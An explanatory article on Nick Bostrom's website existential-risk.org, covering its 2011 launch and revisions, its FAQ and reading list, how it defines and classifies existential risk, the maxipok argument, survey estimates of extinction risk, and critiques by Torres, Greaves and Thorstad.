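# existential-risk.org: Nick Bostrom's website on existential risk

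## What is existential-risk.org, and what became of it after 2024?

existential-risk.org is a small website by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about threats to the long-term future of humanity. An existential risk, as Bostrom defines it there, is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The site consists of one paper, a list of eleven frequently asked questions with short answers, and an annotated reading list, plus a few videos and magazine pieces. Bostrom put it online in 2011, and its newest dated items are from 2013.

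Bostrom is Swedish and has a background in physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about machine intelligence far beyond human ability. From 2005 to 2024 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University where philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on large questions about the future of civilization. The site's homepage header includes the names of both the university and the institute, but the paper and the answers appear under Bostrom's name alone.

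### Launch and change of address

The earliest trace of the site is a thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for the forum, dates the thread to 20 June 2011 and lists the user XiXiDu as its author. The site's address was then existentialrisk.com, without a hyphen.

Much of the discussion in XiXiDu's *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom* (2011) is about the site's presentation. One reader wrote that the .com ending made the site look "slightly cranky" and that a .org would have been better. The same reader found a disturbing number of typos, thought the design fell short of current standards, and could not tell whom the site was for, since Bostrom mentioned "singletons" and "simulators" without explaining the terms or linking to an explanation. A singleton, in Bostrom's usage, is a world order with a single decision-making agency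 at the top, and the simulators are whoever would be running our world if it were a computer simulation. Another reader pointed out the typo "Homo sapience". Others doubted that most people notice domain endings, and one reader, who liked the design and found the FAQ well written, thought it would be a pity if nitpicking dominated the response. One reply was that the ideas already strike many people as weird, so every small flaw does more damage than it would elsewhere.

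Bostrom replied in the thread, asking for more comments, "nitpicky or not", and agreeing that "all unnecessary crankiness should be eliminated". He said he would correct typos as people found them. He wrote that he was no web designer and would gratefully switch to a nicer design if a reader made one. He wanted a little more data before "taking the plunge" on a new address. He later reported that he had moved the site to existential-risk.org, changed the visuals and revised the paper. XiXiDu updated the opening post to match on 16 December 2011, which is why the June thread has the later address in its title. The site was therefore online by June 2011 and had moved by mid-December.

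One answer in the FAQ suggests why the domain ending may have mattered. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) says that gloom is probably not what has held the field back, since plenty of people work on war and famine. He suspects instead that the topic seems silly, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened, the largest risks sound futuristic, the subject has attracted doom-mongers and crackpots, and there was not yet a real tradition of serious scholars and prestigious institutions doing careful work on it. If he was right, a site that looked like a crank's would have confirmed the prejudice it was meant to overcome, and the Oxford names in the header were useful for avoiding that impression.

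### An older site, from 2008

There is no evidence that existential-risk.org existed before 2011. Some of the material its reading list points to is from 2008, but that material belongs to a different website of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), global-catastrophic-risks.com. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, a category that includes existential risks. FHI used the other site to publicize a conference it held on 17–20 July 2008 and a book of essays from the same year, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The "Latest News" there stops in May 2009, with a notice that videos from the conference are online. An April 2024 copy of the existential-risk.org homepage has no news section.

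The older site also has a different subject, global catastrophes, which have occurred many times even if one counts only disasters that killed more than ten million people. The examples on its front page include the An Shi Rebellion of the eighth century, the Black Death and the two World Wars, none of which was an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Both sites report the result of an informal survey that FHI ran during the 2008 conference, in which the participants' median estimate for the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. Existential-risk.org gives the figure in its reading list and warns that the poll was informal.

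### One paper under three titles

When the site opened, its main new content was *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011), a 41-page draft under review at a journal. According to its abstract, the paper elaborates the concept, improves the classification of such risks, and describes "some of the theoretical and practical challenges" they pose.

By December the paper had a much bolder title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom, 2011). A user called lukeprog announced it on LessWrong on 11 December, by GreaterWrong's dating, in a post titled *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"* (2011), which described the new version as "substantially rewritten". The abstract's focus had moved from a concept to priorities for action. Instead of describing the challenges, Bostrom now set out to show how reducing existential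 risk can guide action for people with utilitarian concerns, using a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Readers on LessWrong mostly liked the paper, though one wished it did not end on a sentence containing the word "multidecadal", and another pointed out that a hostile AI would also count as Earth-originating intelligent life.

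The journal was *Global Policy*. In 2012 the LessWrong Wiki's *Existential risk* page already listed the paper as forthcoming there, under a slight variant of the second title. A manuscript from the same year has the third and final title, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and the article came out under that title in February 2013 (Bostrom 2013). "Global priority" is a weaker claim than "the most important task for humanity", but the abstract is the same under both titles, so whatever the reason for the change, Bostrom did not retract any of his summary of the argument.

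Traces of the earlier versions survive. The December 2011 version was on the site as concept.pdf, a file named after the title Bostrom had just dropped. His personal homepage still describes the 2013 article with a shortened form of the abstract he wrote for the first draft in 2011, including the challenges.

### The questions and answers

The FAQ was also revised, on a smaller scale. Version 1.0 dates from 2011, and the homepage now offers version 1.2, from 2013. In between, a bibliography entry lists *Frequently asked questions* as Bostrom (2012). The first questions cover what existential risks are, which are the biggest and how likely they are. The next ones address doubts a newcomer might have, such as whether we should stop technological progress, whether people have always predicted the end of the world, and whether we should instead help people in need now. The last two are about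 what to do.

Bostrom concedes that history is full of false prophets, and that they do harm by using up people's willingness to respond and making sensible work look foolish by association. He doesn't think people can solve this simply by trusting science and ignoring superstition, because overconfident predictions can look scientific. He gives those of the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome in the early 1970s as possible examples. Strict scientific methods are also of limited use for many of the biggest risks, since nobody has a rigorous way to predict how people will use technologies that do not exist yet. Bostrom still thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that such technologies are safe, or to attend only to the smaller risks that are easy to quantify.

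The method for studying the rest depends on the risk. Researchers can examine impact craters and use telescopes to study asteroid risk, and they can run simulations of climate change. For future technologies, Bostrom proposes theoretical modelling to work out what physically possible technologies could do, then which safeguards are feasible, and then the strategic setting in which people would deploy them.

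The practical advice begins with two examples. More money for mapping large asteroids would probably reduce existential risk only slightly, since asteroids pose little existential risk over a century. A somewhat better project might be a deep underground refuge, stocked for a decade or more and continuously occupied by a quarantined population, so that some people would survive a plague, a nuclear winter or a collapse of food production and could farm again afterwards. Bostrom does not put much weight on either. He recommends research, because so little was known about which measures work that finding out was a strong candidate for the most cost-effective thing anyone could do. He had an obvious interest in recommending this, since he directed an institute that did such research and asks for donations to it in the next answer. But the premise was reasonable in 2013, when the field was tiny.

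Bostrom corrected the typos that readers had reported, as he had promised. "This suggests and important point" now has "an important point", and *Homo sapiens* is spelled correctly. But version 1.2 introduced new typos, such as "actiev" for "active" in the closing paragraphs of the PDF. The PDF also still refers readers to "The Concept of Existential Risk", with a link to the address that Bostrom had given up in 2011. The web text of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses the final title, so somebody updated the web text but not the PDF.

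### The homepage and its reading list

The homepage lists the 2013 article as "new paper", below the header and a row of videos. Two "selected media" items follow. One is "Omens", a long piece by the journalist Ross Andersen in *Aeon* from 25 February 2013, based on an interview with Bostrom. The other is a page in *Science* from 8 March 2013 by the astronomer Martin Rees, on the denial of catastrophic risks.

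The reading list takes up most of the page. It has six headings:

- other general discussions on existential risk and human extinction
- global catastrophic risks
- popular literature
- Fermi paradox (the homepage adds "great filrer", for "great filter", the idea that some step on the way to a spacefaring civilization is extremely improbable)
- value theory
- observation selection theory and other methodology

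There is no heading for AI. The last heading covers a problem specific to this field, which is that nobody is around to observe a world in which humanity has died out. Our survival so far is therefore a biased sample, and may be weaker evidence of how safe we have been than we would like.

Each entry has a line or two of comment, and the comments are the most useful part. Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that there was a fifty-fifty chance of this century being our last. The comment points out that he meant the end of our present civilization, which need not involve extinction or any other existential catastrophe. Another entry is a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on very small probabilities. If an analysis puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake is far greater than that, and most of the real risk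 may come from the possibility of a mistake.

Bostrom wrote or co-wrote ten of the twenty-one annotated entries, so the list is largely a guide to his and his colleagues' thinking, though it includes dissent. Under value theory, Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk should be the dominant concern for many consequentialists comes just before "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), in which the philosopher James Lenman argues that it does not matter when humanity goes extinct, provided it doesn't happen very soon. If Lenman is right, most of the argument in the site's main paper fails. The same heading includes the economist Martin Weitzman's claim that most of the expected harm from climate change comes from improbable extreme outcomes, followed by John Broome's critique.

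### The closure of FHI, and the site since

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford had set it up within the Faculty of Philosophy in 2005, for an initial three years, and by Bostrom's count it grew from three researchers to about fifty at its peak. On its farewell page, the institute reports growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom describes several years of "increasing bureaucratic strangulation". Both accounts come from the institute's side and omit the faculty's reasons, so they are better evidence for the order of events than for the cause. Bostrom takes some comfort that support for this kind of work is now much broader, and he thinks the institute had essentially served its purpose.

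Bostrom has left Oxford and is now the principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. In August 2026 his homepage still linked to existential-risk.org under the heading "Virtual Estate", along with his sites on the simulation argument and on observation selection. The description of existential-risk.org there was "Human extinction scenarios and related concerns".

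There is a second copy of the site at existential-risk.com. This hyphenated address is not the one from 2011. The copy has the same contents, including the "new paper" of 2013, and the same header naming Oxford and FHI. Somebody adapted it slightly, because the title page of Bostrom's paper there has the .com address where the 2012 manuscript had the .org one. Bostrom himself links to the .org site.

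The last answer in the FAQ, on how readers can help, is out of date now that FHI has closed and can't take donations. Bostrom first suggests spreading the ideas, for instance by linking to the site or translating the papers, but he thinks the best contribution most people can make is money. The first organization he names is FHI, which "seeks to recruit the most brilliant minds". The second is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, formerly the Singularity Institute, which has since turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt to the development of superintelligence. He also mentions an Existential Risk Reduction Career Network and two projects that were still plans in 2013, a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark was founding with others. Both plans went ahead, and the Future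 of Life Institute became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

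## How does the site define existential risk, and who adopted the definition?

The term "existential risk" is nine years older than the website. Bostrom (2002) introduced it in *Existential Risks* for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For the site's definition, Bostrom kept both halves but qualified each. Extinction now has to be "premature", because everything dies out eventually, if only because the universe runs down. The lost potential has to be for "desirable" development, because humanity could also develop in terrible ways, and losing the potential for that would be no catastrophe.

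In both papers, whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could completely rule out the disaster beforehand. The 2013 paper also gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion in it.

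### The grid of scope and severity

In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks into six categories, by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and "terminal". Existential risks are the global, terminal ones. Damage can be terminal without killing anyone, as a life sentence or a severe brain injury would be for an individual. A Nazi-style Reich that ruled for a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

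Aging is hard to place in this grid because it kills people everywhere, which makes it look global and terminal, yet humanity survives. According to Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), this is why Bostrom added a category for effects across generations in 2008. The 2013 grid has five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). It has three levels of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing, where "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk has at least pan-generational scope and crushing severity. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions that one could add "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity (fates worse than death), but he doesn't explore either.

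The new rows may not solve the problem, since aging will also kill every future generation unless somebody finds a cure. Torres answers that aging kills each individual but leaves the population alive, which is sensible but depends on a particular reading of "scope". Torres also objects that the scale mixes space with time. The bombing of Hiroshima was local, but its effects lasted for generations, so it belongs on two levels. Torres would give space and time separate axes, which would keep existential risks in the worst corner and make lesser disasters easier to place.

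### The four classes

Both papers divide existential risks by how the story ends, whatever the cause. The classes correspond roughly:

| 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|
| **Bang:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| **Crunch:** human life goes on but can never become posthuman | **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives without ever reaching technological maturity |
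| **Shriek:** posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form | **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal way that nobody can put right |
| **Whimper:** a posthuman civilization gradually loses what we value | **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good |

Bostrom's main change was to replace "posthumanity" with technological maturity as the standard. Technological maturity means having capabilities close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and run minds on computers. It would count as mature without doing any of this, as long as it could develop the means easily and quickly.

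An engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it infects could cause human extinction. Another intelligent species might then evolve in the billion or so years that Earth remains habitable. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, particularly if the disaster also killed the great apes, and the new species might lack the qualities that we have reason to value. He therefore counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some moral theories would regard as fairly benign.

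Permanent stagnation could come from a stable world government that blocks technological change and keeps power through constant surveillance and mind-control drugs. It could also follow a collapse of civilization if the survivors could never rebuild, for example because the collapse had destroyed an essential resource. Bostrom also considers endless cycles of collapse and recovery. Their cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilization every time but too weak to kill everyone, and no civilization could ever learn from its predecessors how to avoid it. The more cycles there are, the more likely it is that one of them breaks the pattern.

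Bostrom's least controversial example of flawed realization is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that it doesn't use. A flawed realization can also start well and then decline, for example if humanity reaches maturity so divided that rival factions are bound to waste the resources of space in a race to colonize it. In 2002 Bostrom would have called a slow decline of that kind a "whimper", so the table's last two rows don't match exactly.

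Subsequent ruination might come from hostile extraterrestrials, or from the simulators if we live in a simulation. Bostrom considers it improbable because a mature civilization would have colonies in many places, have few dangerous inventions left to make, and be good at foreseeing trouble. We can do nothing about it now except try to reach maturity in good shape. Extinction at the very end of the universe does not count as subsequent ruination. Bostrom calls that outcome an existential success if humanity has fulfilled a reasonably large part of its potential by then.

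The site's FAQ is looser than the paper about when extinction is premature. In the version credited to the Future of Humanity Institute, it is enough that humanity still has potential left to realize, or that the universe has not yet reached its heat death. Taken literally, this includes the extinction of a civilization that had fully realized its potential but died out slightly before the heat death. The paper avoids this by defining "premature" as before technological maturity.

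### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason why the biological concept of a species should coincide with what we value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a loss, and it might be a great improvement. Permanently preventing all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. According to the FAQ, people merging with intelligent machines or replacing themselves with them would not necessarily be a catastrophe either, unless the new beings' lives were far worse than ours.

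Torres offers a counterexample to the 2002 definition. Suppose somebody uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer, where it copies itself, becomes superintelligent and exterminates everyone else. The copies then colonize the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, so no existential catastrophe has happened under that definition, which seems absurd. Torres suggests defining the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. Under the 2013 wording, Bostrom could reply that the extremist's future is not a "desirable" one, but he would then need a value judgment to classify even the murder of everyone else as an existential catastrophe.

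Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of rival definitions, agrees with Bostrom that the definition should not be tied to the human species, but adds that the surviving life should be sentient, meaning able to have experiences. If non-sentient machines replaced us, that would be extinction under Greaves's wording and a flawed realization under Bostrom's. They disagree only about the label, since both would normally regard the result as a catastrophe.

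### Does never reaching technological maturity count as a catastrophe?

Bostrom says that human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive categories, because one can tell whether they have occurred without deciding what is good. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a standard of value by which to call a future "dismal" or its prospects "good". He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. A jar of sterile pebbles is plainly not a democracy, but we can't classify some other things without making a value judgment.

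Counting stagnation as a catastrophe still requires a value judgment. If a people farmed contentedly until the sun made Earth uninhabitable, but never developed much technology, their permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's classification, however good their lives were. The FAQ accepts this consequence on the grounds that humanity needs advanced technology to realize its full potential.

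Torres objects that this notion of "potential" comes from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. An anarcho-primitivist might think humanity will fulfill its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness rather than output. Torres thinks no facts could settle the dispute. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) identify a second assumption behind Bostrom's early work, the form of utilitarianism that says we should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding happy people. Anyone who rejects both views has much less reason to consider the farmers' history a disaster.

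Bostrom concedes part of this objection, saying that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. But the objection still seems right about the classification. A primitivist could accept his general definition, which requires the loss of a potential for *desirable* development, and still deny that the farmers lost anything desirable. His description of permanent stagnation doesn't allow for that disagreement.

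### The argument for keeping options open

Bostrom has another argument for avoiding existential catastrophe, which does not depend on knowing what a good future looks like. Our ideas about value may be confused, he says, and we may be unable even to imagine the best outcomes. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, we might choose one that seemed ideal at the time but was dismally flawed, even if everyone agreed on the wish. It therefore makes sense to preserve our ability to recognize what is valuable and steer toward it. Ideally we would also improve that ability by acquiring better judgment, better global coordination and more technology without corrupting our values, but an existential catastrophe would end that process.

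This leads Bostrom to an unusual view of sustainability, which he explains by comparing humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stay on its launch pad for a long time, until the weather destroys it, and can coast in space for a very long time. In midair, it burns fuel quickly and can't stay where it is. Hovering would save fuel and be more sustainable in the sense that the rocket would stay in one place for longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It is better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity is like the rocket in midair and should look for a sustainable *trajectory*, even if that takes it through less sustainable states.

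Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should develop technology as fast as possible, because some inventions could be fatal to a civilization that has not yet learned to coordinate. He considers it fortunate that nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. The next weapon might not need anything like it. Enough surveillance to stop anyone from building such a weapon could permanently put a repressive regime in power. He says there is no known solution to the problem of how fast to develop technology, unlike the problem of how fast a rocket should burn its fuel.

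The argument gives even a primitivist a reason not to destroy humanity's ability to develop technology, because the primitivist might be wrong. It gives weaker support to the idea that humanity must reach technological maturity. A society that could resume technological development at any time, but never chose to, would keep its options open for as long as it lasted, yet it would still count as a case of permanent stagnation. The rocket analogy makes this hard to see, because a rocket in midair can't wait. Bostrom and his critics disagree partly about whether humanity can.

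### How the definition spread

Beard and Torres say existential risk studies began as a unified field with the 2002 paper, and call its definition "perhaps the most canonical". Earlier writers had mostly discussed particular dangers, such as nuclear war, and had worried about extinction or the collapse of civilization. Bostrom put these dangers in one category, together with futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had.

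That was the bigger step, and Bostrom took it before the website existed. Some other ideas on the site also come from his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which pointed out that nobody can learn to manage such risks by trial and error, and that markets may undersupply protection against them because it benefits everybody. The FAQ's comparison of an existential catastrophe to a life sentence or severe brain damage reuses his earlier examples of terminal risks for one person. The site added the revised definition and grid, technological maturity as the standard, the argument about keeping options open, and a summary short enough to quote.

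The press noticed the 2013 paper mainly for a chart showing the number of papers on various topics listed in Scopus, a database of academic literature, in August 2012. Sean Coughlan's BBC News report of 25 April 2013, *How are humans going to become extinct?*, said there had been more academic papers on snowboarding than on human extinction the year before. The chart's caption does not limit the count to one year, so the BBC probably misread it. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called Bostrom's complaint about papers on dung beetles and snowboarding "amusingly wrong-headed", since someone will devote their life to any topic that exists. A better objection is that counting papers on extinction in general misses research on particular dangers, which Bostrom himself notes is plentiful. The BBC article is almost entirely about extinction, and its readers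 would not have learned that people could survive an existential catastrophe.

Online communities concerned with these risks adopted the broader meaning. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the 2002 definition and then quotes the FAQ on why "humanity" does not mean *Homo sapiens*. It credits the FAQ to the Future of Humanity Institute. The wiki still lists bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, the classes Bostrom had replaced.

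Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord wrote the most successful rewording, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post that compares the definitions, quotes Ord as defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that destruction. Unlike Bostrom's definition, Ord's does not list extinction separately. But Ord keeps Bostrom's broad idea of who counts. A related post, *are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

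Recent work on AI risk often uses Ord's wording or something close to it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses it to distinguish between the most extreme losses of control, from which society could never recover, and less absolute ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, and several million deaths would be enough for a risk to count as catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites both Bostrom's 2002 paper and Ord, and distinguishes the disappearance of our species from the loss of humanity's future. It classes human extinction as existential because it explicitly assumes that extinction would also end humanity's prospects.

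Some philosophers would rather define the concept by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, proposed a definition of this kind, and Greaves works out several versions. The basic idea is to use immediate, painless extinction as a benchmark. If extinction would reduce expected value by 100 units and the threshold is one half, then any event that reduces it by more than 50 units is an existential catastrophe. One advantage is that technology isn't part of the definition, so the contented farmers count as a catastrophe only if their future is worth much less than humanity could otherwise have expected. But the benchmark works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad, a view Greaves notes is controversial.

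Greaves also shows that it is hard to say when a catastrophe happens. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it. Years later everyone else finds out. If we measure the loss by how much worse the future looks once we learn of an event, the discovery is an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery merely revealed it. One of Greaves's solutions is to consider how much an event would *cause* the prospects to worsen, and to ignore what we learn from it about harm already done.

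*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) keeps the site's 2013 definition but questions the word "drastic". Once we count futures in which humanity survives, it is unclear why we should care only about very large losses, since a smaller loss could also last as long as civilization does. Bostrom has said that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He agrees that it is a less useful guide to our choices if they are spread evenly in between.

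## Why does the site say that preventing existential risk should come first?

Bostrom argues that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much future value that reducing its probability even slightly would do more good than almost anything else people could do for humanity. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to disagree. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of humanity survives, nearly all of civilization's possible history can still happen.

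To quantify the loss, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. This impersonal view counts the lives of possible future people equally with those of people alive now. A person-affecting view counts only what is good or bad for particular people, in this case those already alive. On that view, the loss would be about eight billion lives, which is terrible but not astronomical. Bostrom worked from a person-affecting view in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

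### The arithmetic

Bostrom's most conservative estimate leaves out space travel. If a billion people are alive on Earth at any given time for another billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. (Some copies of the FAQ have lost the superscript and show this number as "1016".) If humanity spreads through the part of the universe it can reach, Bostrom's lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

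The next step is to multiply the loss by a change in probability. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸ lives in expectation. The 2013 paper correctly gives this as "a hundred times the value of a million human lives". The version of the FAQ credited to the Future of Humanity Institute gives "ten times the value of a billion human lives", which is a hundred times too high.

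The more extreme example also contains a mistake, this time in both texts. Bostrom gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The result should be 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom gives a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too small. Neither mistake affects his conclusion, since even a hundred million lives is a great many. But numbers this large are hard to check by intuition, because 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ lives feel about the same.

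In the FAQ, Bostrom says one might argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, and that saving a billion people would matter mainly for its side effects on existential risk, which could be good or bad. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the premises.

### Maxipok and its limits

Bostrom concludes that when people act for the good of humanity, their main concern should be to reduce existential risk. He bases a rule on this, called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability that no existential catastrophe happens. He presents the rule as an aid to setting priorities and says it isn't absolute, because there are clearly other moral ends. His practical reason for using it is that people seldom act purely for the good of humanity, so it would be a shame to spend the little effort they do make on projects that feel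 good but achieve little.

Bostrom is even more cautious in the FAQ when he discusses people in need now. He says that the easy answer is to help them *and* reduce existential risk, and that this may be correct. Thoughtful people disagree about the underlying questions in population ethics. He claims only that, on certain widely held moral assumptions, reducing existential risk is a dominant priority, provided that the methods are "deontologically permissible", meaning that they don't violate moral duties, so maxipok does not permit murder for the sake of the far future.

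Maxipok sounds like maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, but following it leads to very different choices. No action can eliminate existential risk. For example, a change in the state of empty space might have started in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy us without warning. Because imminent extinction is a possible outcome of every action, a follower of maximin would choose whatever is best on the assumption that it is about to happen. Bostrom says that under maximin we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. A follower of maxipok would consider how likely extinction is and try to make it less likely.

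### How high is the risk?

According to the FAQ, estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have examined the question. Bostrom warns that these estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment and that the real risk might be much higher or lower.

The range is based partly on the informal poll from the 2008 conference, which gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) also reports medians for extinction from particular causes: 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. The median for an AI disaster that killed at least a billion people was also 5%, so the respondents seem to have thought an AI disaster on that scale would probably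 kill everyone. The median for a nuclear war that killed at least a billion was 10%, ten times the median for extinction by nuclear war.

Sandberg and Bostrom say the results should be treated with caution. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than most. And the poll asked about extinction, which is only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe, so even accurate answers would not give the total existential risk.

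The 2013 paper also cites the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. Over a century this comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The assumed rate is weak evidence because the review used it to discount future costs and benefits and did not try to measure the risk. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum thread that collects such figures, calls it an upper-bound modelling assumption.

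Bostrom's argument would still hold if the risk were lower, because even a small probability matters when so much is at stake. He also distrusts very small estimates because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in their paper on the site's reading list, the estimates themselves may be wrong. If an estimate of one in a billion has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, and the disaster would then have a one in ten thousand chance of happening, the possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. This does not make every imaginable disaster worth worrying about, since the one in a thousand and one in ten thousand figures are also guesses.

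### Does a high risk make prevention less valuable?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that a continuing risk of 20% per century would undermine Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom treats a reduction of 10⁻⁸ as a 10⁻⁸ chance of getting the whole billion-year future. But humanity gets that future only if it survives ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the probability of this is (1 − *r*) to the power of ten million. For this to be even 10⁻⁸, *r* has to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction is enormous, and that it is largely beyond our control because later generations would also have to keep the risk down.

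Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of reducing risk in this century alone. In the simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% and 999*v* if it is 0.1%. Subtracting *f* from this century's risk adds *fv*/*r* to the future's value.

In Bostrom's conservative example, *v* is a billion lives and *f* is 10⁻⁸. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the reduction is worth 50 lives, compared with the hundred million he calculated. If the risk stays at 0.1%, the reduction is worth 10,000. Surviving the present is therefore less valuable if we expect the future to be dangerous, just as curing a patient of one disease achieves less if another is likely to kill them next year. This is a problem for people who cite a high risk as a reason to work on prevention.

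More generous assumptions raise the value of prevention less than one might expect. Thorstad considers a future in which value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is a hundred times as valuable as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20%, but about five million if it is 0.02%. In the model without growth, cutting a 20% risk by nine tenths in *every* century is worth only 45 present centuries. The best way to reconcile a high risk now with an astronomical value for prevention is to suppose that the risk will be high for a few centuries and then fall to a very low level for good. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, and considers it poorly supported.

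The choice of model can change practical decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favorable estimate was a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, which is more than his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

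Thorstad also objects that Bostrom counts how many people Earth could support, rather than how many are likely to live here. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if they settle at 1.66 children per woman worldwide, no more than 20–30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 300 lives, even if there is no further risk of extinction. But this projection requires birth rates to stay below replacement for as long as humanity exists, which is hard to believe over thousands of years.

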